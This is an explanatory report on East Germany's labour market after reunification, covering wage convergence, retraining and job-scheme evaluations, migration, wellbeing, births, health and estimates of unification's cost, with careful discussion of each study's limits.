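To measure how the reshuffling affected pay, Findeisen and colleagues estimated how much each plant paid compared with other plants for similar workers. Between 1992 and 1997 Eastern wages rose from 53 to 67 percent of the Western level, which they measure as 25.7 points of extra growth. Surviving plants that raised pay across the board account for 14 points. Changes in who worked where account for 10.7 points, or about two fifths, though they cautiously say at least a third. Most of this came from large plants that both cut staff and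 raised pay. Over the whole period to 2014 the share is close to half, as it was in an earlier version of the paper, Dauth, Lee and colleagues (2019), *Labor Reallocation and Convergence*.

The study is unfinished, and Findeisen and colleagues do not claim that the moves caused the pay rises. Some of their own results count against the simple explanation that changing employer raised pay. When they recalculated pay growth for 1992 to 1993 as if Easterners had changed employer only as often as Westerners, it was almost the same, because those who stayed also had large raises. They think that people found better positions inside their firms. Union contracts could have produced the same pattern, since many of them included regular steps towards Western pay. Gathmann's 2004 draft attributes a substantial part of older workers' later gains to unions and state-owned firms. Hunt also found that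 the reward for changing jobs was high in 1990–91 and fell greatly afterwards, when Findeisen and colleagues start measuring.

The records cannot show why somebody changed occupation. A toolmaker who became a warehouse clerk in 1993 may have hated toolmaking since he was 16, or he may have been good at a trade no longer in demand, and the data would look the same in both cases. Findeisen and colleagues reduce the problem by comparing people within the same occupation and industry, and by checking that younger colleagues in the same plants did not move as much. This makes it unlikely that older men were simply stuck in the worst firms, but they may still have had the most outdated skills within a given firm.

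The two explanations also overlap. A worker who spends twenty years in the wrong job learns things that are of little use in the right one, so his experience will seem worthless when he moves. But a misplaced worker should recover quickly after the move, while one whose skills are obsolete has to start again on a beginner's pay. The evidence is mixed. Older Easterners' wages grew quickly in the 1990s, but by 2000 those born between 1936 and 1945 earned around 65 percent of what Westerners their age did, compared with almost 80 percent for those born after 1965. Gathmann found no return to GDR experience over the whole period. On balance, it seems likely that general skills and formal training kept their value, that much of what people had learned on the job did not, and that people who found better jobs made up part of the loss.

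### The people who never worked again

All these wage studies leave out people without jobs, who have no wage to measure. If a firm dismisses a 56-year-old fitter whose skills it no longer wants, he drops out of the data, and the average pay of older workers may even go up.

Almost 900,000 people aged 55 or over left the labour force under an early retirement programme that ran until December 1992, according to Gathmann's draft. Findeisen and colleagues therefore leave out everyone over 54, and their records start only in 1992, after most of the job losses. Of the 10.7 points of wage growth they attribute to reallocation, 1.5 come from changes in who was employed at all, a part that grows when badly paid people lose their jobs.

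Krueger and Pischke checked whether job losses had distorted their results by looking only at people who worked continuously from 1989 to 1991, and found much the same pattern. Experience therefore did lose value among those who kept working, but this check doesn't measure how much larger the fall would have been among those who did not.

Gathmann used two methods to account for people without work, who are missing from the wage data. The first assumes that they would all have earned less than the typical worker and recalculates the median wage for each age group. On that assumption, the gap between the youngest and oldest Easterners in how far they had caught up with the West more than doubled between 1990 and 2000, whereas it changed little among people in work. Gathmann acknowledges that the assumption is too strong, because some well-paid people also retired early. The second method predicts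 who works from household circumstances and adjusts wages accordingly. Its results suggest that the exit of low earners inflated older workers' wage gains by up to 20 percent.

### Qualifications and sex

The least qualified workers kept their place in the pay scale but lost their jobs far more often than others. Krueger and Pischke report the following unemployment rates for the East in 1991.

| Highest qualification | Unemployment rate |
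|---|---|
| No training after school | 33% |
| Apprenticeship | 10% |
| University degree | 6% |
| Master craftsman | 2% |

Unskilled workers' pay at first rose more than anyone else's. Krueger and Pischke, as well as Hunt, think union contracts and government policy kept it above what employers would otherwise have paid. Bird and colleagues had predicted in 1992 that workers whose skills had lost their value would end up unemployed rather than badly paid. Hunt (1999), in *Determinants of Non-Employment and Unemployment Durations in East Germany*, found that better educated and better paid people spent less time out of work. Later, from 1991 to 1996, the better educated got the larger raises.

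The master craftsmen had spent years in practical work, much like the people whose experience lost its value, but they also held a certificate that a new employer could recognise. A skilled worker without one had to persuade an employer that he had learned something useful during a long career in a bankrupt *Kombinat*.

Much less is known about women, since both the 1992 paper by Bird and colleagues and the study of social security records cover only men. Women's unemployment rate in the East was 13 percent in 1991, against 7.6 percent for men. Yet Hunt found that women were among those whose pay rose most, both in 1990–91 and over the next five years, and Krueger and Pischke found that the pay gap between the sexes narrowed. Part of that narrowing may have come from the worst-paid women losing their jobs, which raises the average wage of the women still working. Gathmann estimates that women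 with long careers lost somewhat less than men, 23 percent against almost 30. But each year of work after unification added much less to a woman's pay than to a man's, so women had a harder time earning back what they had lost.

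## Did retraining and public job schemes work?

Short training courses helped many East Germans find regular jobs. Retraining for a new occupation helped women but not men, according to the most detailed study of the early 1990s, partly because officials had trained most of the men for construction, which was about to slump. Public job schemes gave people an income and something to do, but later evaluations found that they did little to help most participants find regular jobs. The state also relied on two larger measures, short-time work and early retirement, which kept people off the unemployment register without finding them new jobs.

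Active labour market policy is public spending that keeps people in work or returns them to it, such as training and subsidised jobs. In 1992 this spending exceeded 9 percent of eastern Germany's GDP, according to *The Curse and Blessing of Training the Unemployed in a Changing Economy* (Lechner, Miquel and Wunsch, 2005). Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia spent between 0.3 and 1.4 percent of theirs.

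### What the state paid for

Short-time work normally helps a firm through a temporary slump by cutting workers' hours, while unemployment insurance replaces part of their lost pay. In the East, the Federal Labour Office also paid this benefit where nobody expected the work to come back. In April 1991 about 2 million people were on short time and some 800,000 were unemployed, according to Ketzmerick (2016), in *The Transformation of the East German Labour Market*. Lechner and colleagues think the main aim that year was to stop the official unemployment rate from soaring. The rules became stricter in 1992, and by 1993 only about 150,000 people were on short time.

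The roughly 900,000 people who took early retirement at 55 or over received an allowance instead of unemployment benefit and no longer had to look for work.

Under job-creation schemes, the state paid for temporary jobs with town councils, associations and social organisations in fields such as youth work, environmental protection and tourism. The work had to serve the public and could not compete with private firms. On average, about 400,000 people held such jobs in 1992.

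About 760,000 people started publicly funded training in 1991. A quarter of them took courses of up to nine weeks that assessed their skills and taught them how to look for a job. Other courses updated people's skills in their own occupation and took nine months on average in 1994. Retraining for a new occupation took 22 months on average and sometimes up to three years, whereas most of Germany's eastern neighbours ran courses of no more than six months. Trainees received an allowance, which from 1994 was 60 percent of their former net pay, or 67 percent if they had children.

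In the second half of 1991, about 2 million East Germans were on short-time work, in job schemes, in training or in early retirement, by Ketzmerick's figures. That was almost twice the number of registered unemployed. The mix of measures then changed, as Lechner and colleagues' figures for labour market spending show.

| Share of Eastern labour market spending | 1991 | 1993 | 1995 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
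| Short-time work | 33% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Early retirement | 9% | 25% | 5% | under 1% |
| Job-creation schemes | 10% | 17% | 20% | 15% |
| Training | 14% | 19% | 17% | 12% |
| Unemployment benefit and assistance | 27% | 31% | 45% | 60% |
| Total spending, including items not listed | €15.4 bn | €27.7 bn | €21.2 bn | €24.1 bn |

### How to measure what a course achieved

To judge a training course, researchers have to estimate what its participants would have done without it. Lechner and colleagues studied people aged 20 to 53 who became unemployed in 1993 or 1994 and drew benefits. Their sample contained 1,304 trainees and 4,604 people who did not start a course in those two years. They combined employers' social insurance reports with records of benefit payments and training courses, and followed each person for eight years.

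The courses fell into three groups by length and purpose. Short training lasted up to six months and long training lasted longer. Both mostly built on the occupation a person already had. Retraining led to a qualification in a new occupation and was planned to last about 20 months on average.

Eight years after retraining began, 47.6 percent of participants held a regular, unsubsidised job, compared with 34.4 percent of those who had not retrained. The 13-point gap overstates the effect of retraining, because the two groups differed from the start. For example, the retrainees were five years younger on average, and younger people find jobs more easily.

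Matching is a way to remove such differences. From age, sex, schooling, last job, earnings and local conditions, the researchers estimated how likely each person was to enter each kind of course. They then compared every participant with non-participants who had been about equally likely to enter it. For retraining, the calculation was:

effect = participants in regular jobs − matched non-participants in regular jobs = 47.6 − 40.3 = 7.3 points

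Nearly half of the original gap therefore came from differences between the people who took the courses and those who did not. The researchers counted from the day a course began and treated trainees as unemployed while it lasted, so that a course could not look successful just by keeping people busy.

### Early losses and later gains

People on a course have less time to look for work and miss jobs they might otherwise have found, an effect called lock-in. Lechner and colleagues found that this effect was larger for longer courses and that gains appeared only one to three years after a course ended. Most earlier studies of the East used small surveys and found no effect or a loss, perhaps partly because they covered shorter periods.

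The early losses in this study may be somewhat exaggerated. Before 2000 the records did not separate subsidised jobs from regular ones, so a non-participant who entered a job-creation scheme counted as employed. The results after eight years do not have this problem.

By then, short training had raised regular employment by 13 percentage points. The estimate for long training was 3.8 points, too small to distinguish from zero. In the longer run, trainees earned about €100 to €200 more a month than similar people who had not trained. These averages combine very different results for men and women. In the table below, an asterisk marks a result that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if the course had no effect.

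| Effect after eight years | Regular employment, men | Regular employment, women | Monthly earnings, men | Monthly earnings, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short training | +20.7 points* | +11.7 points | +€355* | +€190 |
| Long training | −11.2 points | +11.0 points* | −€96 | +€228* |
| Retraining | +0.8 points | +25.5 points* | +€4 | +€386* |

The loss for men in long training is an outlier, since the effect was indistinguishable from zero in almost every other month. The groups were also small. Only 98 men in the comparison had taken short training, so the true gain could be well above or below 20.7 points.

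Training did not reduce registered unemployment in the long run, even where it raised employment. Lechner and colleagues suggest two reasons. Time on a course counted as insured work, so trainees who found no job could draw benefits for longer. Many people who had been out of work for years also gave up and left the labour force, which took them off the register.

### Why retraining failed the men

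About 71 percent of the men who retrained were preparing for construction work, mostly in the skilled building trades. Only 11 percent had come from construction, while a third had been metalworkers or mechanics. Among women, just 5 percent trained for building work, about a third for office jobs, and nearly a fifth for health care, social work or education.

Construction looked like a sensible choice in 1993 and 1994. The East was rebuilding its houses, roads and offices, and construction's share of employment rose from 6.4 percent in 1989 to 16 percent in 1994, according to Ketzmerick. Unemployment was 9 percent in the building trades, against 15 percent among metalworkers. The boom began to fail in 1995 and 1996, just as the retrained men started looking for work. By 2002 unemployment was 28 percent in the building trades and 19 percent among metalworkers, so a metalworker who had spent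 two years retraining as a roofer had moved into an occupation with worse prospects.

The officials had followed the same rule for men and women, training people for occupations with low unemployment at the time. The rule happened to work for women. Unemployment in health care, social work and education was 9 percent in both 1994 and 2002, and in office jobs it stayed below the Eastern average. But the rule could fail even when officials applied it carefully, because an occupation's unemployment rate when a course begins is a poor guide to demand two years later.

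Lechner and colleagues say this is only part of the explanation. They inferred it from the timing and the choice of occupations, without comparing men who retrained as builders with men who retrained for something else.

Fitzenberger and Völter (2007), in *Long-Run Effects of Training Programs for the Unemployed in East Germany*, also used administrative records and matching, but found that retraining brought no consistent gain and had similar effects on men and women. If they are right, the construction slump cannot be the main reason retraining disappointed, because so few women had trained for construction.

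The two studies do agree that courses in specific professional skills can work. Fitzenberger and Völter found lasting gains from the largest programme, which taught such skills. In *Employment Effects of the Provision of Specific Professional Skills and Techniques in Germany*, Fitzenberger and Speckesser put the gain at about 10 points one year after the courses began, with a weaker effect in the East than in the West. The evidence is therefore stronger for courses that build on existing skills than for retraining for a new occupation.

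### What matching can miss

Matching gives the right answer only if the researchers can observe everything that affects both who enters a course and who later finds work. Lechner and colleagues had no record of what caseworkers thought of a person's motivation or ability. The estimates overstate the benefit of training if caseworkers favoured keen applicants, and understate it if they favoured the people in most difficulty. Work histories can partly stand in for motivation, but in the East the records went back only to about 1991.

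About 17 percent of the non-participants took a course between 1995 and 1997, so the study compares people who trained in 1993–94 with people who did not train then, rather than with people who never trained.

The method also cannot show how training affected total employment. If a woman retrains as a bookkeeper and gets a post that would otherwise have gone to another unemployed bookkeeper, the study counts her job as a gain, although total employment has not changed. Such displacement was probably common in an economy with so few vacancies.

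The results are also weak evidence about the mass programmes of 1991 and 1992. Training records from those years are incomplete, and Lechner and colleagues note that the early courses were poorly targeted and often very general, because their main purpose was to keep people out of the unemployment statistics.

### Later evaluations and the job schemes

Researchers have better data on job-creation schemes from 2000 onwards. In *The Employment Effects of Job Creation Schemes in Germany*, Caliendo, Hujer and Thomsen (2005) followed 11,151 people who entered a scheme in February 2000, about 8,000 of them in the East. They matched these participants with people from a pool of nearly 220,000 other unemployed Germans and counted only regular jobs as a success.

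Five months after joining the schemes, East German men were 14 percentage points less likely to have a regular job than similar men who had stayed out, and women were 9 points less likely. In the West, the gap for men was 21 points. This lock-in effect, in which taking part keeps people from regular work, was smaller in the East because those who stayed out had fewer jobs to find. By the end of 2002, almost three years after the start, Eastern men were still 2.9 points behind and women 1.4 points.

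The long-term unemployed were an exception and gained from taking part, so Caliendo and colleagues recommended that the schemes concentrate on them. The effects on some groups were harder to judge. The researchers had to leave out a quarter of the Eastern women who had been unemployed for less than 13 weeks because they found no comparable non-participants.

Results for the 1990s look better but are based on a different measure. Eichler and Lechner (2002) found that public employment programmes in the eastern state of Sachsen-Anhalt reduced participants' risk of unemployment. This is consistent with the later result, because people can stop being unemployed without finding a regular job, for instance by leaving the labour force.

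Lechner and Wunsch, in the Institut für Weltwirtschaft's *What Went Wrong in East Germany and What Can Be Done?* (2007), compared seven kinds of training and two kinds of job scheme that began between 2000 and 2002. After two and a half years, none of them had made participants more likely to hold a regular job. Over that period, people in job-creation schemes had spent five months less in regular work than the similar people they were matched with. People on courses that led to a full vocational qualification had spent ten months less. But these courses took about two years, and similar retraining in the 1990s had shown gains only after about 35 months, so the study may have ended too early to judge them.

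Job schemes and the long vocational courses did the most harm to the people with the best prospects. Among unemployed people with above-average chances of finding work, they cut regular employment by about 30 percentage points. By the end, they had no significant effect on those with the worst prospects. Someone who would have found a job in three months gives up far more by spending a year in a scheme than someone who would have found nothing.

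It isn't clear why training did so much worse than in 1993–94. When Lechner and Wunsch counted subsidised jobs as employment, as the older records had done, most of the losses disappeared, but they still found no gains. The courses, the participants or the labour market may have become worse, and Lechner and Wunsch leave the question open.

They argued that training can help when vacancies exist and applicants lack the skills to fill them, but that the East, with a fifth of its workforce unemployed, had too few jobs. They concluded that the state should stop trying to improve participants' chances of regular work and instead use cheaper schemes to keep people occupied and maintain their skills. Whether such support itself kept unemployment high is a separate question.

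### What short-time work and early retirement left behind

The records used in these later studies do not show short-time work, so the evidence on it is weaker. Ketzmerick judges that it mostly postponed unemployment, and that many people lost their best chance of a new job while they waited.

His main evidence is a comparison of farms and factories. Agriculture lost more than three quarters of its jobs and industry more than 60 percent. Farms dismissed people quickly and seldom used short-time work, and many former farm workers moved into construction, trade and local government while those sectors were still hiring. Three years later their employment rate was hardly below the average. Industrial workers tended to wait for their firms to recover, partly because they feared losing benefit entitlements if they left, and by 1992 most of the new openings had gone.

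The comparison does not adjust for differences between the two groups. It also does not show that everyone on short time should have left at once. There were not enough openings in 1991 for two million people, and those who left early took jobs that others then could not have. Short-time work probably affected who became unemployed more than it affected how many people did.

Early retirement also reduced later job openings for others. Most workers over 55 left Eastern firms within about two years, which spared many younger colleagues from dismissal. But hardly anyone reached retirement age over roughly the next decade, so few jobs opened up. Social plans, which protected long-serving staff and parents in mass dismissals, had already cut the number of young employees. Many firms were left with an almost entirely middle-aged workforce.

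The gap in retirements came just as a large group of young people was entering the labour market. In the 1970s the GDR had introduced family policies that helped to raise births from about 180,000 a year around 1975 to about 240,000 in the early 1980s. These children left school and training from the mid-1990s, when firms had few vacancies. Around 2000, between 40 and 50 percent of those finishing vocational training were unemployed or in a public scheme. Weak growth also contributed, so early retirement explains only part of this.

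For a time, the state paid for almost one in three apprentices to train in centres instead of at firms. Only about half of those trained in the centres found a job within a year. Employers looked down on the certificates, and the centres often took people whom firms had already rejected.

From around 2011, employers that had hired almost no young people for years struggled to fill their training places. The small generation born after reunification was leaving school, and the middle-aged workers whom these firms had kept in 1991 were reaching retirement.

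## Who left the East, and how did those who stayed fare?

More than a million people, about 6 percent of the Eastern population, moved west between 1989 and 1991, according to Burda and Hunt. Young people were the most likely to leave, and those who left were more skilled than those who stayed. Few of the workers who lost their jobs in later years moved west. Most people who stayed had more money within a few years, but at first they were less satisfied with their lives, and they had far fewer children.

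### Departures and returns

Western offices registered 133,000 arrivals from the East in November 1989, the month the Wall opened, and 74,000 in January 1990. By June the figure had fallen to 11,000. Akerlof and colleagues think many of the first movers feared that the border would close again, and that the rush ended once people knew they could leave at any time. The deutsche mark arrived too late to explain the drop, though the promise of it may have contributed.

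Over the following decade people also moved the other way. Burda and Hunt break down the change in the Eastern population as follows.

| Eastern population, 1989 to 1999 | People | Share of 1988 population |
|---|---|---|
| Moved to the West | −2.45 million | −14.7% |
| Moved in from the West | +1.24 million | +7.5% |
| Deaths | −2.00 million | −12.0% |
| Births | +1.22 million | +7.3% |
| Net arrivals from abroad | +0.42 million | +2.5% |
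| Registered change | −1.46 million | −8.7% |

The rows do not quite add up, and figures on foreign migration are missing for 1990. Some people are also counted twice, because between 18 and 29 of every hundred Easterners who moved west later went back. Others were ethnic Germans from Russia and eastern Europe, whom the state settled in the East and who often moved west soon afterwards.

Migration from East to West rose again in the late 1990s and peaked at about 192,000 people in 2001, according to *Determinants and Income Effects of Commuting and Migration* (Siepe and Smolny, 2011). From 2005, about 137,000 people a year moved west and about 90,000 moved east. In 2017, more people moved east than west for the first time, according to Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb). Not every eastern state has gained people. In 2024, Saxony had a net gain of 2,619 people from moves within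 Germany, while Thuringia had a net loss of 5,571, according to the federal statistical office (Destatis). Thuringia lost another 6,051 in 2025 and had no net gain from any other state, according to its statistical office, the Thüringer Landesamt für Statistik (2026).

### Did people leave for pay or for jobs?

In February 1991 Akerlof and colleagues asked East Germans what would make them leave for the West. They interviewed 255 people, mostly in four cities, received 301 usable answers to a written questionnaire, and questioned 107 students separately. Respondents rated their chances of working in the West from 0 (under no circumstances) to 10 (definitely). Among the non-students, 38 percent chose 0, 1 or 2, and only 8 percent chose 8 or more. Over half of that 8 percent thought they might commute instead of moving.

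Higher pay did not tempt workers in the East much to move west. On average they expected to earn 154 percent more there, although the real difference was about 100 percent, and those who expected the largest gains were no keener to go. If they lost their jobs, 85 percent said they would wait for a secure Eastern job at their current wage, typically for six months, and only 11 percent of that group would then look for work in the West. Family and friends kept many at home, and 86 percent agreed that they should help rebuild the Eastern economy.

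Uncertainty about finding work mattered more than the wage gap. Of the students who preferred the East at equal pay, 75 percent would wait for an Eastern job if they were reasonably sure of getting one, but only 35 percent would wait if they had a 50 percent chance of getting one within a year. Akerlof and colleagues concluded that prolonged unemployment would drive people to leave, but the wage gap alone would not. They expected people to leave slowly, partly because unemployment benefits at first replaced about two thirds of net pay. Even at the 1989 rate, the 2.6 million people who were unemployed or on short-time work would have taken more than eleven years to emigrate.

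The survey recorded intentions, and its sample was not representative. The economists deliberately included many unemployed people and reached too few women and villagers. Apart from the students, everyone they asked had already begun their working lives in the East, while many of the people who actually moved were just starting theirs.

Burda and Hunt tested whether wages and unemployment in the origin and destination states could explain how many people moved from each German state to every other state each year from 1991 to 1999. In 1992 the flow from East to West was shrinking by 14.5 percent a year. Rising Eastern wages explained more than half of that decline, and unemployment added very little.

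Their equation relates the logarithm of the number of movers to the logarithm of the wage in the state they leave. For people aged 18 to 24 the coefficient is −2.686, so a 10 percent rise in wages at home multiplies departures by 1.10^−2.686, or 0.77, which means 23 percent fewer people leave. The other figures below come from the same calculation.

| Age | Departures if home wages rise 10% | Departures if unemployment at home rises 10% |
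|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | −23% | no clear effect |
| 25–49 | −14% | about +1% |
| 50–64 | −6%, not distinguishable from zero | about +3% |

In *Staunching Emigration from East Germany*, Hunt (2006) found that rising wages greatly reduced emigration, while rising unemployment had little effect, because the young responded to pay at home and hardly at all to unemployment.

The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. People who lost a job went west more often, as Akerlof and colleagues had predicted. In the German Socio-Economic Panel, 15 percent of emigrants and 30 percent of commuters had recently been laid off, compared with 6 percent of stayers. But people who had been laid off were older than the typical mover, who went west to study or take a first job. A 20-year-old with no job to lose had reason to stay and study if Eastern employers were likely to pay well later. Union leaders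 had said that higher pay would stop people from leaving, and for the young they seem to have been right. Burda and Hunt think the same high wages may have put older workers out of work.

This evidence is also limited because the data begin in 1991, after the first rush, and the estimates do not account for any effect of departures on wages, though Burda and Hunt expect this omission to make the effect of pay look smaller than it was. Wages and unemployment together explain at most half of the new rise in emigration in the late 1990s. Burda and Hunt suspect that people had been waiting for Eastern wages to catch up and left once it was clear that this would not happen soon.

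### Who moved and who commuted

*Staunching Emigration from East Germany* found that young emigrants were much more skilled than stayers, judging by their education and earlier pay. Older emigrants were only slightly more skilled than stayers, and commuters were no more skilled. Siepe and Smolny, however, found that schooling did not affect which Easterners moved between 1995 and 2008. They looked only at people in work, which leaves out anyone still studying in the West. They also found that living with a child made Easterners much less likely to move.

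Of the Easterners who shifted either their home or their workplace to the West in the 1990s, 62 percent commuted rather than moved, at least at first. Women made up more than half of the employed people who stayed in the East, but only about a third of the commuters. Burda and Hunt cite Hunt's earlier finding that mothers' lower rate of commuting held back women's wage growth.

Burda and Hunt find that commuters' monthly pay doubled on average from one year to the next, while emigrants' pay rose by 83 percent and stayers' by 14 percent. These are raw changes, and much of the gain came in the first years. Siepe and Smolny compare movers' pay with what the same groups earned while working in the East, using data from 1995 onward, when the pay gap was smaller. They estimate a gain of about 15 percent for commuters and 20 percent for emigrants.

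### Following a former colleague

In 1997 Eastern wages were still a quarter below Western ones and unemployment was at least twice as high, yet net emigration was close to zero. Hunt's earlier paper, *Why Do People Still Live in East Germany?* (2000), takes its title from this puzzle. People may have stayed because they did not know how they would do in the West. In the 1991 survey, 65 percent thought it would be hard to find a job there, although Easterners who had already moved were finding work faster than unemployed West Germans. Akerlof and colleagues warned that the first movers had probably been unusually enterprising, so those who expected difficulty may have been right about their own chances.

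In *Workplace Connections and Labor Migration*, Hansch, Nimczik and Spitz-Oener (2025) tested whether better information would have affected migration. They linked a GDR register of about 7 million workers in 1989 to later social insurance records, so they knew who had worked together. They followed 246,415 Easterners whose workplaces closed between 1992 and 2005. Only 3.6 percent took a job in the West within five years, though those who did earned about 12 percent more after adjusting for local prices.

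The researchers compared people in the same occupation who lost their jobs in the same closure. Having a former GDR colleague already working in the West raised a person's chance of moving there by about 6 percent. The average chance was 3.6 percent, so this meant roughly two extra movers for every thousand people who lost their jobs. Only colleagues from the same narrow occupation had this effect, not neighbours or people from other occupations in the same plant. Those who followed a colleague went to the same county and employer.

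Former colleagues in the West could help by offering support, such as a bed for the first weeks, or by passing on information about jobs. Support makes a move more attractive whoever gives it, while information can also discourage a move and is useful only if it applies to the person receiving it. To tell the two apart, Hansch and colleagues studied Easterners who had moved and who had at least two former colleagues in the West. They tended to go where the colleague with the better workplace was, especially when mover and colleague had similar earning potential. The researchers attribute this to information rather than support, because workers learn more about their own chances from people with similar earning potential.

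The method assumes that the GDR assigned people to workplaces more or less regardless of the traits that would matter after 1990. People with and without a colleague in the West looked alike in the records, but the records contain nothing about ambition, which colleagues might have shared. The effect is small in any case, so better information would probably have led few more people to leave, and most of those who stayed had other reasons.

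### What the newcomers did to Western wages

Many West Germans feared that the arrivals would push down their pay. Akerlof and colleagues thought the fear exaggerated and worked out what would happen if 2.5 million workers came over ten years and raised the Western workforce by 9 percent:

fall in wages = 0.09 × (1 − 0.65) = 3.15 percent

The 0.65 is labour's share of output, and the formula assumes that firms add no machines or buildings. If they invest enough to equip the newcomers, wages do not fall.

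The actual inflow was smaller. East Germans made up 3.2 percent of German employees in the West at the start of 1992 and 4.1 percent at the start of 1999. *Interacting Product and Labor Market Regulation and the Impact of Immigration* (Prantl and Spitz-Oener, 2014) examines how the inflow affected West Germans with vocational training, comparing occupations and age groups with many newcomers to those with few. Newcomers might choose occupations where pay is rising, which would hide any harm. The economists therefore predicted arrivals from the number of East Germans who had trained in each occupation before the planned economy collapsed.

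The estimated effect of the arrivals on West Germans' wages depended on two German institutions. The Trade and Crafts Code restricts who may open a firm in certain trades. Works councils, which employees elect, give staff a say in how a firm is run, mostly in larger workplaces. In the third or so of the jobs studied where neither had much force, the arrivals lowered the wages of competing West Germans by about 6 percent. In the roughly one-sixth of jobs where both were strong, wages did not fall. In the remaining half, where only one was strong, the estimates were negative but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

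Prantl and Spitz-Oener attribute this to the extra profit firms make when the law keeps competitors out. A strong works council can secure part of that profit for the staff, whose pay then depends less on how many other people could do their work. But steady wages can still leave some people without jobs, which wage estimates do not measure.

The 6 percent is far more than the roughly 1.5 percent that the simple formula gives for an inflow of this size. The formula spreads the effect over all workers, while Prantl and Spitz-Oener measured it among West Germans who competed directly with the newcomers. Wages in this unprotected group still rose by 19 percent between 1986 and 1999, so the arrivals slowed wage growth but did not reverse it.

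### Richer but less satisfied

People who stayed in the East could soon buy much more. Consumption per person rose from 43 percent of the Western level in 1991 to 73 percent in 1995, largely thanks to public money from the West. In 1991, 18 percent of middle-income families of four had a telephone, and by 1998 almost all did. Burda and Hunt cite a study in which 81 percent of Easterners saw their incomes rise during the transition.

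*Life Satisfaction and Economic Conditions in East and West Germany Pre- and Post-Unification* (Easterlin and Plagnol, 2008) found that Easterners' satisfaction with life fell after 1990 and recovered only in part, even as their incomes rose. Surveys from 1993 and 1998, which Hansch and colleagues mention, show Easterners less content than Westerners in almost every part of life. The size of the fall is uncertain because the panel survey reached the East only in the middle of the upheaval, when people's feelings were a poor guide to how satisfied they had been in the GDR.

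Fear of losing work is a likely reason for the drop. Akerlof and colleagues surveyed employed people in early 1991, when their wages were rising quickly on average. Only 39 percent disagreed that they would probably lose their jobs, and 73 percent thought it would be hard to find another one in the East.

Losing a job also meant losing a place in the community. *I have never been unemployed* (Ivanova 2019) describes a man, given the name Mr Baumann, in the Saxon car-making town of Zwickau. He had worked in car distribution in the GDR and then managed dealerships for a Western investor. In the early 2000s the firm dismissed him two weeks into his recovery from a heart attack. He was 58 and never returned to work. For long periods he sat at home and had trouble talking even to his family. Yet he called other unemployed people lazy, and was embarrassed when a newspaper article made him sound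 as if he were complaining. Ivanova argues that people in the town had come to see unemployment as a personal matter rather than a result of what had happened to the economy. One man's story cannot establish that, but if Ivanova is right, some people who suffered from losing their jobs will have been reluctant to say so.

### Fewer births

Births in the East fell by about 40 percent, from 178,000 in 1990 to 108,000 in 1991. *Declining Fertility in East Germany After Unification* (Witte and Wagner 1995) described the fall as a response to the social and economic upheaval. Emigration explains only a small part of it, since even in the peak years just 2.5 percent of the population left. Some couples were probably only postponing having children. Women in the GDR had usually had their first child in their early twenties, several years earlier than women in the West, so births were bound to drop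 for a time when younger women began to wait as long as Western women did.

Chevalier and Marie (2017), in *Economic Uncertainty, Parental Selection, and Children's Educational Outcomes*, found that children born during the slump did worse at school from an early age than children born before or after it. Their mothers differed from other mothers in ways that tend to go with poorer results, and their homes were less stable. When Chevalier and Marie compared these children with siblings born in other years, they found no sign that the time of birth itself did the harm. The crisis seems to have changed who had children, because the people who put off having a baby were mostly those whose children would have done well.

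### Health and deaths

Children already born lived through their parents' job losses. Population Europe's *The post-reunification economic crisis in East Germany and its long-term health effects* summarises a study by Bister and colleagues of people born between 1973 and 1989, whose health they observed between ages 17 and 30. Young Eastern women had worse mental health than Western women, especially if a parent had been unemployed during the crisis. Bister and colleagues found no such difference among men, and none in physical health for either sex.

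Eastern and Western women differed in many ways besides their exposure to the crisis, so comparing them gives only weak evidence of its effects. The link between parental unemployment and harm to children is better supported. In most places, parents who lose their jobs are more likely to have had earlier problems that could have harmed their children anyway. So many people lost their jobs at once in the East that earlier problems are a less likely explanation there, though still a possible one.

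Deaths are harder to connect with the loss of work. Mortality among working-age men rose around 1990 and 1991, and men's life expectancy dipped, though far less than in Russia a few years later. Part of the rise came from road deaths, which roughly doubled between 1989 and 1991 as East Germans bought faster Western cars. Life expectancy in the East then climbed for two decades, and women's drew level with that of women in the West.

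Several changes could have contributed to the long rise in life expectancy. Pensions and benefits increased, and in the same years hospitals received Western equipment and medicines and the air became cleaner as old factories and power stations closed. These changes reached the whole of the East at about the same time, so no group got the higher pensions without the better hospitals. The rise is therefore good evidence that the changes as a whole improved health, but weak evidence of what income support achieved alone.

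## What did unification cost, and what did the money achieve?

By 2013 the German state had spent between €1.5 trillion and €2 trillion more in the East than it had raised there. Around half of the gross spending, or more, went on pensions, unemployment benefits and other social support. Eastern living standards came close to Western ones within about ten years, but output per worker there is still about a sixth lower. Some economists think this social support held back the East's economy.

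### Why the estimates differ

Sinn recalls that Helmut Kohl expected to pay the budgetary cost of unification from the "petty cash". Later estimates range from €0.2 trillion to €3.4 trillion, mainly because economists count different things. *Transferzahlungen an die ostdeutschen Bundesländer* (2018), by the German parliament's research service, compares several of these estimates.

The largest estimate comes from the ifo Institute, an economic research centre in Munich. It added up all public spending on the East from 1991 to 2013, including general federal tasks such as running ministries, which came to about €3.4 trillion. Unification brought the state €1.8 trillion in taxes and contributions over the same years, leaving net transfers of €1.6 trillion. Only about €560 billion of the gross sum went through direct financial transfers to the East, such as investment grants. *Auswirkungen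 veränderter Transferzahlungen auf die wirtschaftliche Leistungsfähigkeit der ostdeutschen Länder* (Kloß, Lehmann and colleagues, 2012) had already set spending against revenue in this way for the state of Saxony.

The German Institute for Economic Research (DIW) instead measured how much more the East used than it produced. Its total of €1.5 trillion is close to ifo's, but the match is partly coincidence. Private investors and lenders financed some of that gap, so the DIW's figure should be larger than a count of public money alone.

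The economist Ulrich Blum estimated transfers at €1.5 trillion and the West's offsetting gains at €1.3 trillion. These gains include what East Germans produced and paid in taxes after moving west, and what Western firms sold to the East. Blum is right that the West gained young, trained workers whose schooling it had not paid for. But most of what migrants produce goes to them as wages, and only their taxes and contributions help repay the public cost.

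| Estimate | Years | What it covers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ifo Institute, gross | 1991–2013 | All public spending on the East | €3.4 trillion |
| ifo Institute, net | 1991–2013 | The same, minus taxes and contributions | €1.6 trillion |
| DIW | Unification to about 2014 | Goods and services used, minus those produced | €1.5 trillion |
| Blum | 1990–2014 | Transfers, minus gains to the West | €0.2 trillion |
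| Enenkel and Rösel | 1990–2018 | Spending on reunification, in 2019 prices | over £2 trillion |

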